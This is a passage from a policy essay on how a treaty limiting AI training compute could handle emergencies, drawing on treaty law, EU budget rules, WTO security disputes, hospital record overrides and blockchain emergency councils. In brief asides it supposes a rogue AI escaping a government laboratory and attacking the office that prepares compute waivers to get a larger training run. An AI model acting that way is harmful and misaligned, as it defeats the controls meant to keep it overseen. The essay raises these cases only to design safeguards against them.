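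The law mostly supports the other parties. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law, reviews the possible grounds for suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). A state that may leave a treaty can arguably take the smaller step of suspending it, but only on the same conditions, which here include the end of the war. Ukraine can't cite a Russian breach, because Russia never joined the treaty. Ukraine's best argument is that circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined, but no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on treaty law, took effect. Whatever its grounds, Ukraine would have to consult the other parties first.

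The Ottawa Convention's bar on wartime withdrawal binds the country under attack, while neighbours that acted before a war could leave. This gives a state that expects to need a forbidden weapon a strong incentive to give notice early. Kolb adds that such strict terms might discourage states from joining similar treaties. A compute agreement that suspended the withdrawal right during a cyberattack or a war would create the same incentives. It would also be harsher on the state under attack, because a government with locked chips could not start its training run, whereas Ukraine's army can still physically lay mines while the legality is disputed.

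### The plea of necessity

Under international law, a state that has to break an obligation in an emergency and has no exception to rely on can plead necessity as a last resort. If the plea succeeds, the state is not responsible for the breach, but the obligation remains in force and the state may still owe compensation.

The leading case concerns two dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build them at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on most of its share because it feared for the region's environment and for Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia responded in 1992 by diverting 80–90% of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in 1997. It accepted necessity as part of customary law, but only in exceptional cases, and held that the state that pleads it is not the sole judge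 of whether it meets the conditions. All five have to hold:

1. The state acted to protect an essential interest.
2. A "grave and imminent peril" threatened that interest.
3. The breach was the only means of protecting it.
4. The breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation was owed.
5. The state had not contributed to the emergency.

Hungary met the first condition, because the Court accepted that a country's natural environment can be an essential interest. It failed the second, because the dangers were uncertain and mostly long-term, and the "mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. Hungary also had other ways to address the dangers. It could have dumped gravel into the river to protect the bed and purified the water for Budapest, even though purification would have cost more. Hungary had also helped to bring the situation about,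 by asking for slower work in 1983 and faster work in 1989, then stopping work three months later. The Court did not need to decide the fourth condition. It also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully when it diverted the river.

A government that broke a compute limit to fight a pandemic would easily meet the first two conditions once people were dying. The third would be harder to meet, because the government would have to show that existing models, fine-tuning and smaller runs would not be enough, even at greater expense. A defensive run against a suspected secret project would probably fail the second condition if the evidence was weak. If the rogue AI had escaped from the government's own laboratories, other states could invoke the fifth. They could also argue under the fourth that a more capable model threatened their own security.

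These conditions would make a sensible checklist for emergency waivers, but a state whose chips block a run cannot plead necessity, because the plea excuses something a state has already done. Hungary could stop work in 1989 without anyone's approval, and lawyers argued about it for the next eight years. A government with blocked chips can use the same arguments to ask the approvers for a waiver, but even a court ruling in its favour would not unlock the chips unless the approvers obeyed it or the chips accepted the court's signature.

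A state could still force its way past the controls and plead necessity to justify the tampering. But if the chips are in sealed enclosures that respond to tampering by erasing their keys or destroying the chip, the state might be unable to use them even if it had a good legal case. The plea might also be unavailable, since a treaty can exclude it explicitly or by implication. Other parties could argue that a limit designed so that no state can lift it alone implies such an exclusion. Negotiators should specify in the treaty whether the plea is available.

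The conditions are so strict that giving up the plea would change the outcome of few court cases. The greater loss would be practical, because states could no longer act first in an emergency that nobody had foreseen. That loss seems acceptable for the largest training runs. Hungary could compensate its neighbour for an unfinished dam, but no payment would reverse the release of an AI system that nobody could control. The loss is harder to justify for a run slightly above the limit, where a mistaken claim would do limited harm and a refusal might lead to deaths.

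### Whether a right to leave replaces other exceptions

A withdrawal right covers unforeseen emergencies, and a party can use it without anyone's approval. It could replace waivers and defensive exceptions if withdrawal were quick enough, but the existing and proposed terms are much too slow.

| Agreement | Ground for leaving | Notice | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events, judged by the party itself | 3 months | None on keeping nuclear plants |
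| Ottawa Convention | Any, with a full explanation | 6 months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Finke's proposal for AI | Extraordinary circumstances | 4 months | None on keeping chips |
| MIRI draft for AI | Extraordinary events, judged by the party itself | 12 months | The party loses its large chip clusters |

The pandemic model would take three and a half days to train on 10,000 H100s, so even the NPT's notice period is about 25 times as long as the training run. A shorter notice period would not solve the problem, because a state that could leave within a week of an outbreak could leave just as quickly to gain a head start, and its rivals would have only a week to react. The rolling 30-day commitments described earlier are a compromise between slow and fast exits.

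Withdrawing from a treaty also removes far more restrictions than the emergency requires. Estonia wanted the option of using mines in its own defence, and it could get that only by leaving the convention and abandoning the whole ban. Under a waiver for one named training run, the rest of the compute limit would still apply and inspectors would stay on site. The other parties would learn what the government trained and could control what happened to the model. If the government withdrew, they would lose all of this just when it was training something dangerous.

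A party's right to withdraw gives the other parties a reason to approve its waiver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a waiver would do the other parties 1 unit of harm and the applicant's departure would do them 10. They are better off approving the waiver if they think the applicant is more than 10% likely to leave when refused. The possibility of withdrawal therefore makes an unreasonable veto harder to sustain, but it also rewards bluffing. Sixteen months after North Korea suspended its first notice of withdrawal, the United States promised it reactors and fuel oil.

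A threat to leave is less convincing as a bluff when leaving would mean a large loss, because a government with no emergency would be unlikely to give up its data centres to support a false claim. Under the MIRI draft, a government would lose so much by leaving that the threat might be unconvincing even in a real emergency. A reliable waiver procedure would therefore matter more there than in an agreement that is easier to leave.

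A right to leave is therefore a poor substitute for other exceptions, but it is useful against dangers that build up slowly. The European states that left the Ottawa Convention could accept six months' notice because Russia had not attacked them. A state worried about a growing AI programme outside the agreement could plan the same way. A state that expects the others to refuse it a waiver in a sudden crisis may give notice beforehand, while it still has time to leave.

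## Self-declared security exceptions in European budget rules and world trade law

A state that withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty decides for itself whether an emergency justifies leaving. In the European Union, a member that wants to exceed its budget limits because of a crisis has to ask the other members, who vote on the request. In world trade law, governments have argued for decades over whether anyone but the state itself may judge its security interests. States have used the budget and trade exceptions heavily since 2018, so there is now a record of how strictly others examine a claimed emergency and how long the exception lasts.

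### The general escape clause, 2020–2023

Under the EU treaties, a government's yearly deficit should stay within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and its debt should stay below 60% of GDP or fall towards that level. The Stability and Growth Pact adds detailed rules for meeting these reference values. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks the budgets, and national finance ministers take the decisions in the Council. A state that breaks the limits can face an "excessive deficit procedure", in which the Council prescribes how it should return to them.

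The general escape clause lets all members depart from the normal requirements together in a severe economic downturn. On 20 March 2020, as COVID-19 shut down much of the economy, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (2020) proposed using the clause for the first time since its creation in 2011. Ministers agreed three days later and set no ceiling on the extra spending and no end date.

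In June 2021 the Commission proposed to keep the clause, first used because of the pandemic, until the end of 2022. Agence Europe's *Return to normal application of EU fiscal rules* reports that one of the Commission's vice-presidents said the clause would no longer apply as of 2023. But in May 2022 the Commission recommended keeping it for another year. Agence Europe's *European Commission recommends maintaining freeze on Stability and Growth Pact* (2022) attributes the recommendation to uncertainty caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

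The European Fiscal Board, an independent panel of economists that advises the Commission, grew more critical each year. In 2021 it considered the original activation of the escape clause justified but thought politicians had too much discretion over renewing it, as Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use of EU fiscal rules escape clause* reports. The European Fiscal Board (2022) noted that the EU economy had grown by more than 5% in 2021, and its chair said the clause had continued "without a sufficient economic case being made". The economy grew by another 3.5% in 2022, and the European Fiscal Board's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) concluded that the Commission had in effect suspended the rules that year although the conditions for the clause no longer applied.

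Governments also used the freedom to spend on more than the emergency. The Board found that spending in 2022 grew faster than prudent even excluding temporary pandemic and energy measures, especially in countries with high debt. Most of the energy support was not aimed at vulnerable households.

The clause ended in December 2023, but the old rules never fully returned because governments replaced them in April 2024. I think the Board's criticism is fair. The exception was right in 2020 but lasted at least a year too long. Every finance minister who voted on an extension also benefited from it, so none of them had a strong interest in ending the exception.

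Raising a compute limit for all parties at once during a pandemic prevents any one party from gaining a head start, but it also leaves no rival to insist on restoring the old limit. An end date built into the chips would help only if the parties could not extend it as easily as EU ministers extended the suspension of their budget rules.

The 2024 reform tightened the procedure. Under Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024), the general clause lasts one year, and each extension adds at most another. The European Fiscal Board must give an opinion on every extension. If this rule had applied in 2020, ministers would have had to renew the clause three times to keep it until the end of 2023, probably against the Board's advice in the later rounds. They could still have renewed it, because the article does not limit the number of extensions or make the Board's opinion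 binding.

### A capped exception for defence

Under the new rules, the Council caps the growth rate of each state's net expenditure, usually for four or five years. Net expenditure excludes items such as interest payments. The Commission records any deviation from the agreed path in a "control account". A separate national escape clause lets a single state depart from its path if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances, and if the extra spending does not endanger the sustainability of those finances over the medium term.

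In March 2025 the European Commission invited every member to use this clause to rearm. Its *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) argues that Russia's war against Ukraine and threat to European security are exceptional circumstances for all of them. The terms are much narrower than those of the general clause. The table also shows an extension to energy spending that the Commission proposed in 2026.

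| | General clause, 2020–2023 | Defence clause, from 2025 | Energy extension, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Severe economic downturn | Russia's war and its threat to Europe | Energy shock from the conflict in the Middle East |
| Extra spending | No fixed ceiling | 1.5% of GDP a year | 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total |
| Purpose | Unrestricted | Defence | Less dependence on imported fossil fuels |
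| End | Open at first, then moved to December 2023 | 2028 | 2028 |

For a state with a GDP of €500 billion, 1.5% is €7.5 billion a year. If its spending exceeds the agreed path by €9 billion and its defence spending has risen by €6 billion, the clause covers the €6 billion, and the other €3 billion counts as an ordinary deviation.

The Commission added the ceiling, which does not come from the regulation, to protect the sustainability of public finances. In *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure*, a working paper for the think tank Bruegel, Pench (2025) calls the ceiling "legally questionable".

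The choice of baseline makes the exception looser than it looks. The clause took effect in 2025, but the Commission counts the rise in defence spending since 2021 so that states that rearmed early are not at a disadvantage. Under the Commission's wording, a state that raised defence spending by 1% of GDP between 2021 and 2024 and then held it steady could apparently spend an extra 1% of GDP on pensions in 2026. It would use the earlier rise to explain the excess. An exception to a compute limit would not leave this gap if it took the form of a licence for one named training run.

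The Commission also allows for late deliveries. If a government signs a contract for tanks by the end of 2028, the clause still covers their cost when they arrive later, within the same yearly ceiling. An emergency waiver for compute would need a similar rule for training runs that are still going when the waiver expires. Without one, the chips might stop a vaccine project hours before it finished. The cap on operations discussed earlier would prevent developers from using the extra time to train a larger model.

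### Nineteen requests and nineteen approvals

A state applies to the Commission, which assesses the three conditions and makes a recommendation. The Council then decides by qualified majority, normally within four weeks. The Council approved the first 15 states in July 2025, and its *Council Recommendations allowing Member States to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2025) lists them. Germany and Austria followed, and The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats* reports that Spain became the eighteenth.

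Italy was the nineteenth. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) dates Italy's request to 11 September 2026 and the Commission's favourable assessment to 8 October. Bonini's *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa* (2026) reports that the Council agreed on 9 November. The procedure took 59 days, which is quick enough for a budget but about 17 times as long as the training run for the pandemic model in the earlier examples.

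The Council has now approved all 19 requests from the EU's 27 members. The Commission had already declared that Russia's war met the first two conditions for every member state, so only sustainability remained to be examined state by state. Italy passed even though its debt was more than twice the 60% reference value and it was already under an excessive deficit procedure. The approvals do not prove that the examination was lax, because states with weak cases may not have applied.

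Italy's finance minister described the clause as an integral part of the 2027 budget law (Di Capua, 2026, *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*). By then the war was in its fifth year, the government was planning its emergency spending months ahead, and the first condition had come to describe Europe's lasting security situation.

Eight states have not applied, although the Commission invited them to. One reason may be that a state must repay, with interest, whatever it borrows under the clause. This discourages false claims. A compute waiver would lack that deterrent, because the government that received it would gain a valuable model while its rivals bore much of the risk.

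### The clause spreads to energy

A conflict in the Middle East that began in February 2026 pushed up energy prices. On 3 June the European Commission proposed to let states use the defence clause for energy security as well. Under the procedure in *Commission adopts guidance on fiscal flexibility for energy security measures* (European Commission, 2026), only measures that governments decided on after 28 February 2026 qualify, and states have to list them with their estimated costs.

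The Commission kept the overall ceiling of 1.5% of GDP but made an exception to it. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package* (2026), states that had already used their full allowance for defence could receive additional room for energy. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility* identifies these states as Estonia and Latvia. The Commission therefore relaxed the ceiling for the first states that reached it, in the clause's second year.

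Pieter Hasekamp, chair of the European Fiscal Board, told Agence Europe that there had been a clear emergency in 2025 but that the geopolitical case for the energy extension was less obvious. The Board (2026) expects governments to use the new flexibility well beyond what is necessary, as they did with energy support in 2022 and 2023. It also warns against offering exemptions whenever there is political pressure to spend more on something, because doing so encourages the belief that budgets involve no trade-offs.

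A similar sequence could happen under a compute limit. The parties might allow extra training to defend against a rogue AI. Then a pandemic begins, and officials find it simpler to widen the existing permission than to negotiate a new one. Each step may be reasonable, but the permission becomes harder to end because more people rely on it.

### An exception under strain

So far, the defence clause has mostly worked as its designers intended. The Commission expects EU defence spending to rise from 1.5% of GDP in 2024 to 2.0% in 2027, and the normal rules still apply to other spending. In June 2026 the Commission examined five states whose deficits had exceeded or would exceed 3% of GDP. All five were covered by the clause. The Commission concluded that Bulgaria should face an excessive deficit procedure anyway and said it would keep monitoring the other four.

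The *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions, a group of national budget watchdogs, describes the EU's new fiscal framework as functioning but under increasing strain. In a draft of the report, the network's leaders wrote that the national escape clause "has functioned as intended" but had not changed the underlying arithmetic of higher defence spending. In the network's survey, 15 of 32 institutions called defence a very important risk to public finances in 2026, and 23 did so for 2027 and 2028.

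They worry mainly about what happens when the clause ends. The exempt spending does not count as a deviation while the clause applies, but it will count from 2029 unless the Council extends the exception. Governments would then have to cut other spending or raise taxes abruptly. The draft cites an estimate by the European Fiscal Board that the adjustment would exceed 1% of GDP in many cases, well beyond what economists usually consider feasible. In March, the Board had already advised governments in *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026) to plan for permanently higher defence spending before the clause expires.

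If the exceptional circumstances persist, the Council may extend the clause any number of times, by up to a year each time. A qualified majority requires 55% of the member states, with 65% of the population. The 19 states using the clause could form that majority themselves, since they make up 70% of the members and have about 72% of the population. The network's draft mentions a Czech bill, still before the Senate in June 2026, that would extend a national escape clause for defence from 2033 to 2036.

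States have kept within a fixed amount and the Commission still enforces the rest of the budget limit, so it would be premature to say that the limit is dissolving. The weak point is that the exception will expire while states still need it. The parties to a compute limit would face the same problem if they granted a 60-day defensive exception against a secret AI project that still existed on day 61. The exception could then end on time only if they had built a lasting defence in the first 60 days.

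### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947 and now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, limits the tariffs and other barriers that members may impose on one another. Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

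Lawyers disagreed about how much of the clause the words "which it considers" apply to. If they apply to the whole clause, a state decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and no tribunal can review its claim. If they apply only to the word "necessary", a tribunal can check whether the emergency exists before deferring to the state on how to respond.

Governments avoided a ruling on the security exception in world trade law for seven decades, and most used it sparingly. But Sweden stretched it in 1975 when it restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other governments doubted this, and Sweden lifted the restrictions on leather and plastic shoes in 1977.

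The first ruling came in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. The WTO panel's report, *Russia* (2019), states that Ukraine had been unable since 1 January 2016 to send goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail directly across its border with Russia. Ukraine argued that this violated the GATT's guarantee of free transit. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), Russia cited an emergency that had begun in 2014 and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because the exception was "totally self-judging". Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* notes that the United States and Saudi Arabia took a similar position on the exception in their own disputes.

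In April 2019 the panel ruled that it would decide for itself whether there was a war or other emergency, and whether the state had acted during it. An emergency meant armed conflict or something close to it, such as a serious crisis or general instability around a state. Political or economic differences alone were not enough. The state could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to have at least a plausible connection to those interests. The further an emergency was from war, the more fully the state had to explain the interests.

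Russia won under this test because the fighting in Ukraine was well known, the UN General Assembly had described it as an armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, observes that it is unusual for a WTO panel to find no violation.

The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could justify its restrictions by the conflict that resulted from its own seizure of Crimea in 2014. By contrast, a state that contributed to an emergency cannot plead necessity. If a compute limit had a rule like the panel's, a state whose own laboratory let a rogue AI escape could train a larger model in response and gain a head start from its own accident.

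Russia's measures also had economic motives, which Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, try to disentangle from the security interests Russia invoked. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that "trade policy is national security policy". The motives for training a more capable AI model would be similarly hard to separate, because such training would almost always bring both commercial and military benefits.

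### American steel and aluminium tariffs

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened national security. The tariffs applied to allies as well as rivals, and the proclamations set no end date. The US defence secretary had written that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American steel and aluminium production and could get enough despite imports.

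China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case, and panels ruled against the United States in all four on 9 December 2022. The United States had argued that the exception was entirely self-judging, and had also pointed to global excess steel production. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be comparable in gravity to war, and that a glut of steel did not qualify. The United States, unlike Russia, had not established that such an emergency existed, so the panels did not have to decide whether the tariffs were necessary.

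The American government rejected the rulings, stating that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's national security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs because of these disputes. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A panel's report is not binding while an appeal is pending, so the rulings never took effect. In June 2025, during his second term, Trump raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

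The panels showed that outsiders can apply a legal test to a claimed emergency and reach different answers in different cases. They also showed that a ruling achieves little if the state concerned can ignore it. The steel rulings came almost five years after the tariffs began, a delay that would be too long for compute limits because a forbidden training run could be finished in days.

China, the EU, Canada and others put tariffs on American goods within months, before the panels had ruled. In August 2023 a panel found that China's retaliation had also broken WTO rules. Self-judged exceptions to a compute limit could set off the same kind of retaliation, as in the earlier example of American and Chinese defensive runs.

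Article XXI also lets the state decide how long its exception lasts. The United States' tariffs stayed in place until an American president chose to change them, and the steel companies they protected had a strong incentive to lobby for them. The EU's defence clause, by contrast, lapses unless ministers vote to renew it, so its supporters have to win a majority to keep the exception.

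## Emergency overrides in systems that enforce rules automatically

The United States could ignore the WTO's steel rulings because its own customs officers collected the tariffs. When software enforces a rule, people can make an exception only if the designers built in a way around it or somebody can replace the software. Hospitals and blockchains have used such overrides for years. In a hospital, one clinician usually overrides the rule at once and others review the decision later. Some blockchains require several people to approve an override before it happens.

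### Emergency access to patient records

Hospital record systems typically let staff open only the records of patients in their own department. This restriction fails when a patient collapses on another ward or a doctor elsewhere calls for advice. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that in a crisis, access to information matters more than privacy.

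Many systems therefore include a "break-the-glass" function. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, a clinician who overrides the block must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, says that clinicians may also have to retype their password, and that each override may open only part of the record for a limited time.

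Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. They used the reasons staff gave for overriding access rules to find out which needs the rules had missed. Overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and many of the reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically audit it for misuse.

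Hystad gives Røstad's figures for one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. The hospitals' system had one override for emergencies and a general one for legitimate work that the rules did not cover. Staff used the general override 54,096 times, for 17% of all record views, but the emergency override only 67 times.

Later evidence shows a similar pattern. A 2008 study at Rikshospitalet in Oslo found that staff used overrides for about 15% of the documents they opened. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, though these figures may come from the same logs as Røstad's. Hystad counted 33,577 overrides at a hospital trust in southern Norway in August and September 2013, of which 180 were for emergencies. The most common reasons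 were quality control (10,031), enquiries from others treating the patient (6,733) and follow-up work (4,844).

### Poor defaults or weak review?

Most of these reasons describe ordinary hospital work, which suggests that poor default permissions caused most of the overrides. The rules were based on the hospital's departments, but patients and paperwork moved between them. Røstad concluded that permissions should instead follow the course of a patient's treatment.

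Norwegian hospitals have tried "decision-based" access, in which a recorded decision to treat a patient opens the record to the staff involved. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* suggested that this change would probably reduce the burden of overrides. The trust that Hystad studied introduced the system in 2012, and a year later its staff were still making almost 17,000 overrides a month. Hystad gives no earlier count for the same trust, so the change may still have helped. The trust had also made its ordinary permissions broader than it first wanted, partly because staff found overriding tedious.

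A nurse using an automated hospital medicine cabinet normally has to wait until a pharmacist has checked a prescription, but can override the cabinet's lock when a patient needs a drug urgently. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes habitual overriding in non-urgent cases. The causes include queues at the cabinet, confusion over which overrides the hospital permits, and too little training. Writing prescriptions promptly would remove some of the need for overrides.

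Review was weak too, largely because there were so many overrides. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each entry, the 54,096 general overrides would take about 4,500 hours, a month's work for 30 full-time staff. The 67 emergency overrides would take less than six hours. Many of the reasons staff gave were also unreliable. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose the reason they gave. Staff in Hystad's survey complained that the menu often lacked their real reason.

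Some staff misuse their access. Hystad cites surveys in which 13.6% to 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason, though some may have done so with ordinary permissions. An Oslo hospital trust tested software that looks for suspicious patterns. The software analysed 7.3 million record views and passed only 29 to managers. It probably missed many improper views, since a colleague looking at records out of curiosity can appear to be doing routine work.

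Logging also deters some legitimate use. In one survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided information they should have read because the system would record it. A government might similarly hesitate to use a compute waiver in a real emergency if it feared others would later call its claim false.

The Norwegian evidence therefore suggests that poor defaults were the main cause and that weak review was mostly a consequence. Staff rarely used the emergency override, perhaps because they had an easier way to do routine work. Oslo University Hospital decided in 2013 to do without it.

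### The DAO: a theft with no override

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together by running the same software. The Ethereum blockchain also stores programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. In the spring of 2016, one of these programs, an investment fund called The DAO, collected about 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $150 million.

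On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's withdrawal function, which paid out money before reducing the recipient's balance. The attacker's program called the function repeatedly before the balance changed, taking about 3.6 million ether. The fund's rules then locked the money for several weeks, but nobody had the power to return it.

Ethereum's developers first proposed software that would block transactions involving the fund. They dropped the plan when researchers found that attackers could use the software to overload the network. They then wrote a version that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the people who ran the network installed this version, and it took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft.

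A minority refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the ledger, even to reverse a theft. They kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still owned the stolen coins. Everyone who held ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers.

Ethereum's users could get around its rules by installing different software, but owners of chips that accept only jointly signed rulesets would not have that option.

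### Sui: a freeze by the network's operators

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum, which Sui's operators did not control. The organisations that process Sui's transactions, called validators, froze most of the rest the same day by refusing transactions from the attacker's addresses.

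A transaction on Sui needs signatures from validators that hold more than two-thirds of the voting power. Validators with a third can therefore block a payment by refusing to sign. Returning the stolen money required much broader support. By 29 May, validators with 90.9% of the voting power had approved a software change that transferred about $162 million to a jointly controlled wallet without the attacker's signature.

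Critics objected that validators who can confiscate a thief's money can also confiscate anyone else's. The vote only partly addressed this objection because it came after the freeze. But it gave the network's members a week to consider the confiscation, which was harder to reverse than the freeze.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, set up its emergency power in advance. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets holders of the ARB token vote on software changes, a process that typically takes at least 42 days. In "a true security emergency", however, any nine of the Security Council's 12 elected members can change the software immediately. They must later publish a full report explaining what they did and why the emergency justified it.

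The constitution is also designed to prevent one organisation from controlling the Council. No more than three members should come from the same organisation, and blocking a decision takes four refusals. Candidates should not have serious conflicts of interest. An election replaces half the Council each year, and token holders can restrict or abolish its emergency power.

The Council can act quickly. In October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation told it about a software flaw at 12:23 p.m., and the Council completed the repair at 2:30 p.m., according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). A repair in May 2026 took about 66 hours, most of it for review and preparation. Once the change was ready, members signed and executed it in 40 minutes, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The Council had less reason to hurry in this case because any attack using the flaw would have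 had to wait in a seven-day queue.

Joint approval of a compute waiver could be equally quick if engineers had prepared and tested the file beforehand. The pandemic model from the earlier examples takes about 83 hours to train on 10,000 H100s. A two-hour approval would add little to that, but a 66-hour approval would nearly double the total time.

### From repairing software to moving stolen money

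In April 2026 the Council used its power in a new way, to freeze stolen funds. Thieves had taken $292 million from KelpDAO, a financial service that operates on several blockchains. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the Council froze 30,766 ether from the theft within days.

The Council did not have the thief's key. Its report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains that the Council temporarily added a function that could send instructions as if they came from the thief's address. It used this function to move the ether to an address from which only a further governance decision could release it, then restored the original software, all in a single transaction. An inspector who compared the software before and after would find no difference, although the log of changes would show what had happened. Inspectors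 of a compute limit would similarly need each chip's history as well as its current ruleset.

The constitution's example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability that endangers the blockchain itself. A thief with money on Arbitrum is a different kind of problem, but the words "such as" could also cover it. Members of the Arbitrum forum mostly welcomed the freeze but asked the Council to publish criteria for future use. One member, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that nothing in the mechanism limited it to recovering stolen money. Greenfield also described the harm slow decisions can do. During the same incident, the lending service Aave could not change its risk settings in time through its ordinary voting procedure, and users had about $8 billion at risk.

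The Council used the power again after a much larger theft on 29 October 2026. Martin's *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026) reports that hackers moved about $6.36 billion out of the exchange Binance in roughly 20 minutes. Within about a day, the Council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB. At the prices in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), these were worth about $31 million, or 0.5% of the theft.

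Companies that could act alone were much faster. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze $971 million of the digital dollars it issues 37 minutes after the main theft, and three minutes later Circle froze $823 million of its own. The hackers kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

Returning the money takes longer than freezing it. Binance asked Arbitrum's token holders on 5 November to release the frozen assets. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that voting would close on 4 December, followed by a wait of at least 18 more days. Even if the holders approve the release, Binance would wait nearly eight weeks from the freeze. The transfer also depends on court orders and legal protection for the Council's members.

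Some councils have narrower powers. alextnetto.eth's proposal *Security Council*, which the members of ENS DAO adopted for their Ethereum naming service, lets a council cancel malicious proposals. The council's authority expires automatically after two years. Such a council can stop an attack on the treasury, but it could not have seized the Binance hackers' money.

### Speed, abuse and error

| Case | Who could override | Time to act | Later check |
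|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian patient records | One clinician | Immediate | Log, mostly unread |
| Tether and Circle, 2026 | One company each | 37 and 40 minutes | The company's own procedures and the courts |
| Arbitrum, October 2025 | Nine of 12 members | About two hours | Public report |
| Arbitrum, May 2026 | Nine of 12 members | About 66 hours | Public report |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators with a third of the votes | Same day | Vote before the money moved |
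| Ethereum, 2016 | Most of the network | 33 days | None, and the network split |

Allowing an override first and reviewing it afterward is the best choice when minutes matter and a wrong decision does limited harm. If a doctor has to wait for nine signatures to open a record, the patient may die, whereas opening the wrong record invades one patient's privacy. But the hospital cases also show that review achieves little when overrides are routine.

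Joint approval makes it harder for one dishonest person to abuse an override, but it protects outsiders only if some approvers are willing to refuse. No public evidence shows that Arbitrum's Council has used its power to enrich its members. The Council did, however, extend that power from repairing software to moving money without the holder's consent. The requirement for nine signatures did not prevent this because the members agreed.

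Requiring several approvals also catches errors only if the approvers check independently. In February 2025, hackers altered a website that managers of the exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. The managers saw what looked like a routine payment, and their signatures gave the hackers control of about $1.5 billion. More signatures would not have helped if everyone had relied on the same website. Each approver of a compute waiver should therefore inspect the file with its own equipment.

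Attackers may not need to steal a key. Binance's first investigation found no sign that its attackers had stolen one. They may have used an engineer's laptop to reach a system that could submit withdrawals. A rogue AI trying to get a larger training run might likewise attack the office that prepares waivers rather than steal the approvers' keys.

### Rival governments as approvers

The speed of Arbitrum's Council depends on its members mostly wanting the same thing. If each approver had an independent 90% chance of being available and willing to sign (an invented figure), at least nine of 12 would sign in 97% of cases, but all three members of a three-person group would sign in only 73%. Requiring just two of those three would raise the figure to about 97%. If the approvers were rival states, they would be least likely to approve a defensive run against one of them.

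Governments would also find it harder than Arbitrum does to choose neutral approvers. Arbitrum tells voters to reject candidates with conflicts of interest, but the states whose signatures matter most for a compute limit would themselves gain or lose from a waiver. These states might accept outside experts as approvers for small or clearly medical runs, but they probably wouldn't let those experts authorise a rival's military AI.

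The hospital model depends on an employer that can identify and punish staff who abuse their access. A government that overrode its own chips would face only the penalties that other governments were willing to impose. Allowing overrides before review would therefore require a low ceiling in FLOP, as would a notification rule modelled on the Montreal Protocol's.

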